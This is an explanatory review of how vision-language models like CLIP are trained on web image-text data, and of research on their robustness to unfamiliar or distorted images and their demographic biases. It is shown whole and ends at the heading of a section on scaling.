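# Adversarial robustness and fairness of vision-language models trained on web-scale image-text data

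## What are these models, and what would it mean for them to be robust or fair?

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles images and text together. Given a photograph, it can pick the caption that fits, find similar pictures or answer a question about the scene. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions to many billions of image-caption pairs gathered from the web, because labelling that many images by hand is impractical. The two main families are contrastive and generative models. Contrastive models, of which OpenAI's CLIP (2021) and Google's SigLIP (2023) are the best known, place an image and its caption close together in one vector space. Generative models, which include chatbots that accept pictures, take an image and a text and write text in reply.

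A model is robust if it still gives correct answers when an image is unfamiliar, contains a misleading cue or has been deliberately altered. It is fair if it treats demographic groups alike. Researchers mostly study robustness and fairness separately, but failures of both have a common cause. During training, models learn whatever patterns help match web images with web captions, including patterns that nobody wanted.

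### Contrastive training

The standard recipe comes from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP. Training works through the data in batches, and CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs. For a batch of N pairs, one step goes like this:

1. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector. These vectors are the embeddings.
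2. A linear projection brings both sets into the same space, and every vector is then scaled to length 1.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, N × N numbers in all. N of them belong to real pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches.
4. It divides each similarity by a small number τ, the temperature, which stretches the differences between them. Training adjusts τ too.
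5. It computes the loss and changes the weights of both encoders so that real pairs move together and mismatches move apart.

The loss has two halves. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image *i* and caption *j*:

$$L_{\text{image to text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} \qquad L_{\text{text to image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}$$

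In the first half, the fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for an image, out of all N captions in the batch. In the second half, it is the probability that the model gives to the right image for a caption, out of all N images. The loss is the average of the two halves.

Both directions of the loss matter because the image-to-text loss can be low even when a caption matches the wrong photo almost as well as the right one. Suppose a batch contains a dog photo and a cat photo with their captions, and the temperature is 0.01. The dog photo has a similarity of 0.27 with its own caption and 0.24 with the cat caption, while the cat photo has a similarity of 0.26 with the dog caption. Matching the dog photo to the two captions gives a loss of only about 0.05, because the right caption is clearly more similar. Matching the dog caption to the two photos gives a loss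 of about 0.31, because their similarities are so close (0.27 and 0.26).

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduces SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's competition between pairs with a separate yes-or-no judgement of whether each image and caption match. Because each combination is scored on its own, the loss doesn't need a sum over the whole batch to score it. This saves memory and works better than CLIP's loss in batches below about 16,000 pairs; above that the gap closes. Both losses assume that a caption is unrelated to every image in the batch except its own, which Zhai and colleagues call a noisy assumption. For example, if a batch contains two photos of golden retrievers, each photo counts as a mismatch for the other's caption.

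Neither loss distinguishes the features that define a thing from those that often appear with it. If cows usually stand on grass in web photos, green pixels help to match the caption "a cow", and the encoder can come to rely on them. Similarly, if captions that mention a particular profession usually accompany photos of men, the encoder can come to associate that profession with men.

### Zero-shot classification

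A trained contrastive model can sort images into classes that nobody trained it to recognise. The user writes a description of each class, usually "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder embeds the descriptions. The image goes to the class whose description has the closest embedding. With invented similarities for a photo of a dog, and the temperature again at 0.01 (the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed), the arithmetic runs as follows:

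| Description | Cosine similarity | Divided by 0.01 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a dog." | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| "A photo of a cat." | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| "A photo of a truck." | 0.18 | 18 | 0.01% |

A softmax produces the last column by raising *e* to each number in the third column and dividing each result by their total. A gap of 0.03 in similarity produces near-certainty, so fairly small movements of an embedding can overturn a confident answer. The probabilities also depend on which labels are listed. Given a picture of a horse, this classifier will still divide 100% among dog, cat and truck.

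The wording of the text prompt also affects CLIP's accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 such templates. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, an older image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

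### Generative models, and why encoder faults spread

Most generative vision-language models reuse a pretrained image encoder. The encoder divides the image into square patches and produces one vector for each, so a 224 × 224 pixel image with 14 × 14 pixel patches yields 256 vectors. A connecting layer passes these vectors to a language model, which processes them much like words and generates its answer one piece of text at a time. Training compares that text with a reference text.

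In *PaLI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) built an early large example at Google. They took an image encoder already trained on images and fed all its patch vectors to a language model already trained on text. During the main training phase, they froze the encoder and updated only the language model. Other developers update the encoder too. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) tests both settings and describes both as common.

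Freezing the image encoder affects whether its faults can be corrected in later training. If a frozen encoder gives almost the same vectors to two different road signs, the language model has almost no information to distinguish them, however much text it was trained on. An unfrozen encoder can improve if the new training data contain examples that expose the problem.

Many systems share a few encoders. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) lists conversational agents, image generators and image editors among the systems that build on CLIP. SigLIP 2, Google's successor to SigLIP, is now a common choice for generative models. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of encoder and language model, and SigLIP 2 variants hold the top nine places. A weakness in such an encoder may therefore appear in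 unrelated products, and the shared encoder gives attackers a convenient way to practise attacks on them.

This argument does not apply to every model, and the exceptions may be becoming more common. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3, whose encoder was trained from scratch along with the rest of the model, and several models that have no separate encoder. In the paper's experiments, models whose encoder was trained from scratch with the language model did as well on visual questions as models with a pretrained encoder, for the same total computation. If this result leads developers to stop reusing pretrained encoders, shared encoders will explain fewer of the faults that models have in common, though shared web data would still explain some.

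### How the web datasets are made

Most public collections begin with Common Crawl, an archive that publishes a snapshot of the web roughly every month. A program searches the pages for images with alt-text, the short description that screen readers use and browsers display when an image fails to load. It downloads each image and keeps the alt-text as the caption.

Much alt-text is poor. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Of the images with alt-text, 10.9% had useless words such as "text" or "blank". Site owners also write alt-text to improve their search rankings. Curators therefore filter the data, usually with CLIP itself. They compute the similarity of each image to its alt-text and discard the pairs that score too low.

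Three names recur throughout the research:

- LAION is a family of public datasets that a community project assembled from Common Crawl. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, dropped every pair with a similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples, while *LAION-5B* (2022) used 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages.
- DataComp is a benchmark in which teams compete to select the best training set from a fixed pool of web pairs, and also the name of the filtered datasets that came out of it.
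- WebLI is Google's private collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages, from which Chen and colleagues kept the top-scoring tenth to train PaLI.

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of how many image-text pairs are lost before training. The team extracted about 88 billion candidate pairs, tried to download 40 billion of them and obtained 16.8 billion. Removing unsafe material left 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of test images left 13.1 billion. They then randomly sampled 12.8 billion of these to form the pool. Their best filter kept only 1.4 billion. A CLIP model trained on those pairs reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation.

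Filtering works by that measure, but the CLIP model used to filter the data has biases of its own. Hong and colleagues audited the CLIP filter on DataComp's pool and found that it removed pairs relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than others, and that it was more likely to keep Western material. Some of the groups it removed more often were already scarce in the pool. The filtered data are then used to train new CLIP models, so one encoder's faults can pass to later models through the data as well as through reuse of the encoder.

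### What robustness means

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model is trained on and those it is tested on, such as photographs in training and pencil sketches in the test. Radford and colleagues write that CLIP's approach relies on the "naive assumption" that training on such large and varied data would leave no images unfamiliar, and they give the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset as a counterexample. A model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs will usually be more accurate on sketches too, so researchers also measure effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted images beyond what accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts.

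An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes in order to make the model err. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the model's loss most without exceeding a size limit ε:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \text{loss}(x + \delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 4/255, no value may move by more than 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change people rarely notice. In the dog example, the attacker succeeds by lowering the image's similarity with "dog" from 0.27 to 0.25 and raising its similarity with "cat" from 0.24 to 0.26. The model then classifies the image as "cat" and assigns that label a probability of 73%. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly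 under attack. It means little unless reported with ε and the name of the attack, because even a model that isn't robust can score well against a weak attack.

Average accuracy can hide errors caused by misleading cues, so worst-group accuracy is also needed. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses the CelebA dataset of celebrity faces, where the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the misleading cue because blond men are rare. Hair colour and gender together make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, typically blond men. Suppose a model is right on 95% of images in each of the other three groups and on 60% of images of blond men, who make up 1% of the dataset. Its average accuracy is 94.65%, but its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

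### What fairness means

Two measures of fairness run through this literature. A performance gap is a difference in accuracy or error rate between demographic groups: a model that recognises household objects in 92% of photos from rich homes and 84% of photos from poor ones has a gap of 8 points. An association bias is a tendency to link a group with a concept, as when a model gives the label "manager" to 30% of men and 20% of women in comparable photos. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, define it for a model as

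$$\max_{k,\,r} \; \Big|\, \mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k = 0] \,\Big|$$

where $f_r(x)$ is the model's score for label *r*, and $s_k$ records whether the person belongs to group *k*. In words: compare the average score for a label inside and outside a group, and report the largest difference over all groups and labels.

The two measures can come apart completely. Imagine 200 photos of office workers, 100 from each of two groups, and a model that must choose among three labels:

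| Model's answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker (correct) | 90 | 90 |
| Teacher | 9 | 1 |
| Criminal | 1 | 9 |

The model is 90% accurate for both groups, so the performance gap is zero, but it labels people in group B as criminals nine times as often as people in the other group. An audit that measured only accuracy would miss this difference.

CLIP showed a similar pattern. Radford and colleagues tested it on FairFace, a set of face photos balanced by race, and found that it classified gender correctly for 96.9% of men and 97.0% of women. They then added labels such as "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person" to a list of race and gender labels. CLIP put 16.5% of the photos of men and 9.8% of the photos of women into the crime-related classes. The comparison with the invented example is slightly inexact because accuracy and association come from two tests with different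 labels.

The choice of labels also changed the result substantially. With the original list, the model put 35.0% of photos of children aged 3 to 9 in crime-related or non-human classes. Adding the label "child" reduced the share to 4.3%. An association score therefore describes a model used with a particular list of labels. The two kinds of unfairness can also respond differently to the same remedy. When Wang and colleagues scaled training data up to 100 billion pairs, differences in error rates between groups shrank, but association bias did not change.

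### Three places to measure bias

Bias can appear in the training data, in the pretrained encoder and in a system built from that encoder, and each needs its own measurement. For the data, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, collect the captions that contain a word for a social role, such as "sailor". They keep those whose images show only women or only men, and compute the share with women. For the encoder, they embed the same word, take the difference between its average cosine similarity with images of women and with images of men, and divide by the standard deviation. For a finished system, Ramos and colleagues compare, among other things, how accurately it answers questions about photos of different groups.

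These three results are in different units (a share, a standardised difference and a gap in scores), so subtracting one from another cannot show how much bias a step added. Researchers mostly compute correlations instead. A high correlation shows that the ordering carries over from one stage to the next, but not whether the bias grew or shrank.

The word "downstream" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Girrbach and colleagues apply it to CLIP itself, which is downstream of the web data. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) applies it to searches that use an unmodified encoder. Ramos and colleagues reserve it for models whose training alters the encoder's representation. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), "downstream performance" means how well a model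 does its tasks, not how biased it is.

| Work | What "downstream" refers to | Where the measurement falls |
|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and colleagues | CLIP and an image generator, both trained on web data | Pretrained models |
| Ghate and colleagues | Image and text search | A system using an unaltered encoder |
| Ramos and colleagues | Question answering and captioning | A system adapted from the encoder |
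| *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* | Task performance | No bias measurement |

Ghate and colleagues report that encoder bias carries over strongly into downstream results, while Ramos and colleagues report no consistent relation between the two. Both findings can be right. A search with an unaltered encoder ranks its results by the same cosine similarities that Ghate and colleagues use to compute the encoder's bias, so we would expect that bias to closely match the bias in the search results. Adaptation trains the system further on other data and may not preserve the original similarities.

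## How well do the models handle unfamiliar images, and why?

To measure how much accuracy a model loses under distribution shift, researchers compare its accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures. Most of the work on CLIP uses these five:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure behind ImageNet's own test set, with small differences in how crowd workers selected the photos.
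- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 of the classes.
- ObjectNet shows objects against unusual backgrounds, rotated or from odd viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A collects unaltered photos that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, works differently: a program adds blur, noise, weather effects or compression artefacts to ImageNet's own photos.

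### Effective robustness

Effective robustness comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). The calculation starts from a pool of ordinary models, usually trained on ImageNet, and fits a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted set from its accuracy on ImageNet. For a new model *f*, effective robustness is the actual accuracy minus the prediction:

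$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. After this transformation, the ordinary models lie close to a straight line with slope *w* and intercept *b*.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, report that most ImageNet models lose 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose 6. Suppose that an ordinary classifier and a CLIP model both score 75% on ImageNet. If the baseline has a slope of 1 and passes through the ordinary classifier's scores, *b* is −0.566. The last two rows of the table apply that baseline to two invented models:

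| Model | ImageNet | Shifted set | Drop | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 75% | 63% | 12 | 63% | 0 |
| CLIP | 75% | 69% | 6 | 63% | +6 |
| Stronger classifier | 85% | 76.3% | 8.7 | 76.3% | 0 |
| Weaker model | 60% | 50% | 10 | 46% | +4 |

The stronger model loses less accuracy than the weaker one, but it has no effective robustness, because its accuracy on unfamiliar images is exactly what the baseline predicts for a model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet.

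Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. If the CLIP model in the table answered at random on half of the images, its accuracy would fall to about 37.5% on ImageNet and 34.5% on the unfamiliar images. The baseline would then predict 25.4% on the unfamiliar images, so effective robustness would rise from 6 points to 9. Comparisons are safest between models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

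In 2021, Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift. (In the table, reducing the drop from 12 points to 6 would close half the gap.) Years of work on training methods had produced no such gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The 2020 study had found one hint that more training data might help. Among the most accurate models, the main ones above the baseline had trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, although some models with extra data gained nothing.

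### What made CLIP robust?

CLIP was trained on more images than earlier classifiers, and on different ones, with captions instead of labels and a contrastive loss. It also used text prompts at test time. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences.

Training set size was the easiest explanation to exclude. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line relating accuracy on standard test images to accuracy on unfamiliar ones, so size alone doesn't change effective robustness.

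To isolate the effect of the captions, the team needed one set of images with both captions and labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, so they looked up the original titles, descriptions and tags, and recovered text for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. The text included the name of the image's class in 94% of cases. They then trained a CLIP model on these images and their text, and an ordinary classifier with the same type of encoder on the same images and their labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

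The CLIP model in this experiment reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so any benefit of captions that needs far more data would not have appeared. Fang and colleagues therefore also trained a model on web images with almost no language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does gain effective robustness. The model started as an encoder trained on the images alone by SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier, without a language model, on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

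| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels from matched words | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier came close to CLIP on both counts and had similar effective robustness. The prompts and the loss also mattered little. In more than a hundred tests with different prompts, including ones padded with random words, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, just as it would if the model guessed at random more often. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the training distribution, meaning which images the model learned from. Captions still helped indirectly by letting developers collect varied images without labelling them.

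*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) made the training-distribution explanation more specific by comparing CLIP models trained on six public sources, with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each: Flickr (YFCC), Common Crawl (LAION), Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and Conceptual Captions, which contains images with alt-text from many sites. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources followed the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy.

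A model trained on 7.5 million YFCC pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs fell between the models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone, so mixing did not combine the sources' strengths. Using all 30 million pairs raised accuracy but left the model on the same line as the smaller mixture. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, had the same effect as mixing the data equally.

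These results suggest that each data source may simply help CLIP with the kinds of images that source contains. They count against the idea that variety itself makes CLIP robust, because a mixture of two sources is more varied than either one alone.

### Had CLIP already seen images like these?

CLIP may do well on sketches because it trained on sketches or, more narrowly, because it trained on near-copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. Similarity clearly mattered, since CLIP classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no close match.

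To find out how much of CLIP's performance was explained by training images that closely matched the test sketches, the team retrained it without them. They began with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with duplicates and near-duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and left data that resembled the sketches no more closely than ImageNet does.

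Removing close matches to the test images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so the close matches accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead. The researchers concluded that CLIP had learned features that generalise.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, challenged that conclusion a year later. Even after the 2023 team had removed close matches to six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were still renditions. A model could have learned what sketches look like from those.

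The 2024 experiment instead filtered images by style. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture, since photographs keep fine detail while drawings and graphics have flat or simplified surfaces. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted in validation were classified correctly. They then used the classifiers to extract LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million, from LAION-200M. They left out the nearly two thirds of images that met neither threshold. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed natural images and renditions.

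They then trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of about 57 million images each. The accuracies are averages over the cleaned test sets:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only (LAION-Natural) | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

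Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point and more than doubled accuracy on renditions. Training on the random sample worked almost as well with only about 5 to 8 million clear renditions, though the sample also contained many ambiguous images.

The true effect may be slightly larger than the table shows. With 98% precision, about a million images in LAION-Natural could be non-natural, and some of those may be renditions that helped the model. A more serious limitation is scale, since current encoders train on billions of images. But at every size from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of its unfiltered counterpart on most rendition sets, with no sign in that range that more photographs would close the gap.

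The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. CLIP can apply a familiar style to new pictures, perhaps recognising a sketched dog after learning from photographed dogs and sketched cats. It performs much worse on a style that is almost absent from its training data. Training on natural images still helps somewhat with renditions, since models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

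### What if ImageNet is the wrong reference?

Effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy as a neutral measure of how good a model is. That is reasonable when every model in the comparison was trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet is itself slightly unfamiliar to a CLIP model trained on web data.

An invented example shows why this matters. A classifier trained on ImageNet and a CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M both score 40% on ImageNetV2:

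| Model | ImageNet | YFCC test set | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Trained on YFCC-15M | 42% | 45% | 40% |

The model that does worse on the reference dataset seems more robust, because it reached 40% from a lower starting point. This is the CLIP model when the reference is ImageNet, and the ImageNet classifier when the reference is YFCC.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that which models looked more robust depended on the test set used as the baseline. They built a YFCC test set from held-out images, labelled automatically from class names in the captions. At equal ImageNet accuracy, models trained on YFCC generally did better on ImageNetV2, but at equal accuracy on the YFCC test set, models trained on ImageNet mostly did better.

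Their remedy is to use both references. For accuracies *x* and *y* on the two reference sets, the prediction becomes

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x \cdot \text{logit}(x) + w_y \cdot \text{logit}(y) + b$$

which is a plane instead of a line. They repeated the exercise with models trained on 15 million LAION pairs, using ImageNet and a LAION test set as references. These are the LAION models' average results, in percentage points:

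| Shifted set | Effective robustness, ImageNet only | Effective robustness, both references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |

The predictions also became much better. On ImageNet-R, the fit explained 98% of the variation, up from 22%. Because these models helped to fit the plane, which pulls their average towards zero, Shi and colleagues also tested publicly available CLIP models not used in the fit. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. It remained at 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, so the plane doesn't fully explain their robustness.

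This evidence does not establish that CLIP was never robust, because the LAION test set comes from the same kind of web data as the training set, including sketches and paintings. A model that handles renditions well will tend to score higher on this test set, which raises its predicted accuracy and hides part of its advantage. The method also needs a test set that matches each model's training data, so it cannot be applied directly to models with private data, such as OpenAI's CLIP. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and that the shifted sets may no longer be unfamiliar to web-trained models.

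CLIP's robustness to renditions, then, comes mostly from training on renditions. Its higher accuracy is still useful to someone who only needs to sort sketches, but it gives little reason to expect similar success on kinds of images that are absent from the web.

Robustness to shifts among photographs is harder to explain this way. In the 2024 experiment, CLIP models trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on unfiltered LAION data. Near-copies in the training data don't explain the ObjectNet results either. When the 2023 team deleted the 266,025 training images closest to that test set, accuracy fell only from 44.0% to 43.7%. Looser similarity might still explain the results, because the web contains many photos with odd angles and cluttered backgrounds, and nobody has removed those from the training data as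 thoroughly as the renditions.

Some evidence suggests that robust encoders also differ internally from less robust ones. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, compared 16 robust CLIP encoders with less robust models of the same architectures. In most of the robust encoders, a few components of the embedding were far larger than the rest. The team measured this with kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and rises when a few values are extreme. It was well above 3 in most robust encoders and close to 3 in models trained only on ImageNet. Fine-tuning a robust encoder on ImageNet lowered both its kurtosis and its robustness. The pattern could help to identify robust encoders whose training data are secret, but the comparison doesn't show that the large components cause the robustness. Crabbé and colleagues also kept ImageNet as their reference,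 so their division into robust and non-robust models has the same problem that Shi and colleagues identified.

### Rare classes

Even when the web contains a kind of image, it may contain very few examples. Web data are long-tailed, meaning that a few classes appear very often and many appear rarely. An ordinary classifier trained on such data tends to favour the common classes. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), Wen, Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends much less on how often the class appeared in training. They also call this robustness, but it concerns imbalance in the training data rather than a shift at test time.

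Part of the explanation is that CLIP's contrastive training compares each image only with the captions in its batch, while an ordinary ImageNet classifier always chooses among all 1,000 classes. A batch of 1,024 images from ImageNet-Captions, the dataset that Fang and colleagues built, contains only about 600 classes, and a batch of web data covers a far smaller share of everything on the web. When the right answer is a rare class, many of the common classes are therefore missing from the comparison and cannot bias the model towards them.

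Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by training an ordinary classifier on the same kind of task, choosing among a random selection of classes at each step instead of all 1,000. The link between class frequency and the classifier's predictions weakened to about the level of a CLIP model trained with simple template captions. About 100 classes per step worked best on this dataset, and somewhat larger selections reduced the bias less.

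More descriptive captions and more data also reduced the influence of class frequency and raised overall accuracy. Images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes helped CLIP too, but an ordinary classifier couldn't use them because they had no labels. Web images were not helpful in themselves. A sample with the web's extreme class imbalance made CLIP more biased towards common classes than a sample of the same size with ImageNet-Captions' class frequencies. Greater variety within each class partly offset this bias.

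These controlled experiments used ResNet-50 encoders and often fewer than half a million images. Public CLIP models trained on much larger datasets show the same weak link between frequency and accuracy, and the link weakens further as the data grow. This makes the explanation from the smaller experiments more credible.

### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

The older benchmarks cannot show how web-trained models handle something new. Blur, noise and compression artefacts are common online, so even ImageNet-C is now fairly familiar to them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions to be rare even in web-scale data:

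- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photos.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

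The team applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photos from 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "boat", producing more than 130,000 images. To check that these really were less familiar, they used a standard distance between the embeddings of two image collections. LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. They tested 58 vision models, two generative models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. A selection of the results, averaged over all distortions and strengths:

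| Model or observer | Accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best encoder | 67.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP, large encoder | 57.8% |
| Best human | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average human | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 19.9% |

CLIP scores almost three times as high as the ResNet-50 on distortions that neither is likely to have seen, but the two models also differ in size and architecture. In the same results, a medium-sized encoder trained on a larger labelled version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, while a medium-sized CLIP encoder trained on LAION scored 36.4%. This comparison is also imperfect, since the CLIP encoder divides images into coarser patches, but it shows that a model can do well on these distortions without web captions, and that CLIP's lead over the ResNet-50 cannot be credited to captions alone. All the CLIP encoders had also been fine-tuned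 on ImageNet, the source of the test photos, so these are not zero-shot results.

The best models beat the best person by a wide margin when shapes or stickers covered the object, or when the brightness varied. At the highest strengths, stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models were using the visible background. Using the background works in this test, but it would mislead a model if the object appeared in an unusual place. People remained slightly ahead on Mosaic and Glitched images. The models also failed on different images from the ones that people failed on, so similar accuracy doesn't imply that models and people see in the same way.

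The distorted images in LAION-C still contain enough information to identify the objects. Fine-tuning a CLIP encoder on photos with the same distortions raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines. As with renditions, the encoder had failed to use that information until it trained on similar examples.

The two generative models in that study date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. A newer benchmark also tests older models, so it doesn't bring the evidence up to date. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has about 40,000 yes-or-no items based on everyday photos and street scenes, each asking whether the image contains a certain object. Of the ten models evaluated, including GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, most lost 20% to 30% of their accuracy on the hardest items compared with ordinary ones. Several mainly failed to report objects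 that were present, and the share they correctly reported fell by 26 to 43 percentage points, from about 90%.

Lin and colleagues chose the benchmark's "unfamiliar" items using two existing image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2. An object counted as hard if both models gave it a low score or ranked another label above it. The objects belong to common categories, such as cars and people, but typically appear in the background or have an unusual form. Lin and colleagues argue that such cases are nearly absent from the models' training data, but the selection method guarantees only that CLIP and BLIP-2 struggle with them. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that generative models share weaknesses with contrastive ones, as expected if they use similar encoders, than that they struggle with unfamiliar images. Small background objects could also be difficult for any system, whatever its training.

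Some models did better on the hardest items when asked to reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose by about 10% for Gemini and two versions of the open model InternVL, almost entirely because they reported fewer objects that weren't there. They still missed about as many real objects as before.

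## Do larger models and datasets rely less on misleading cues?

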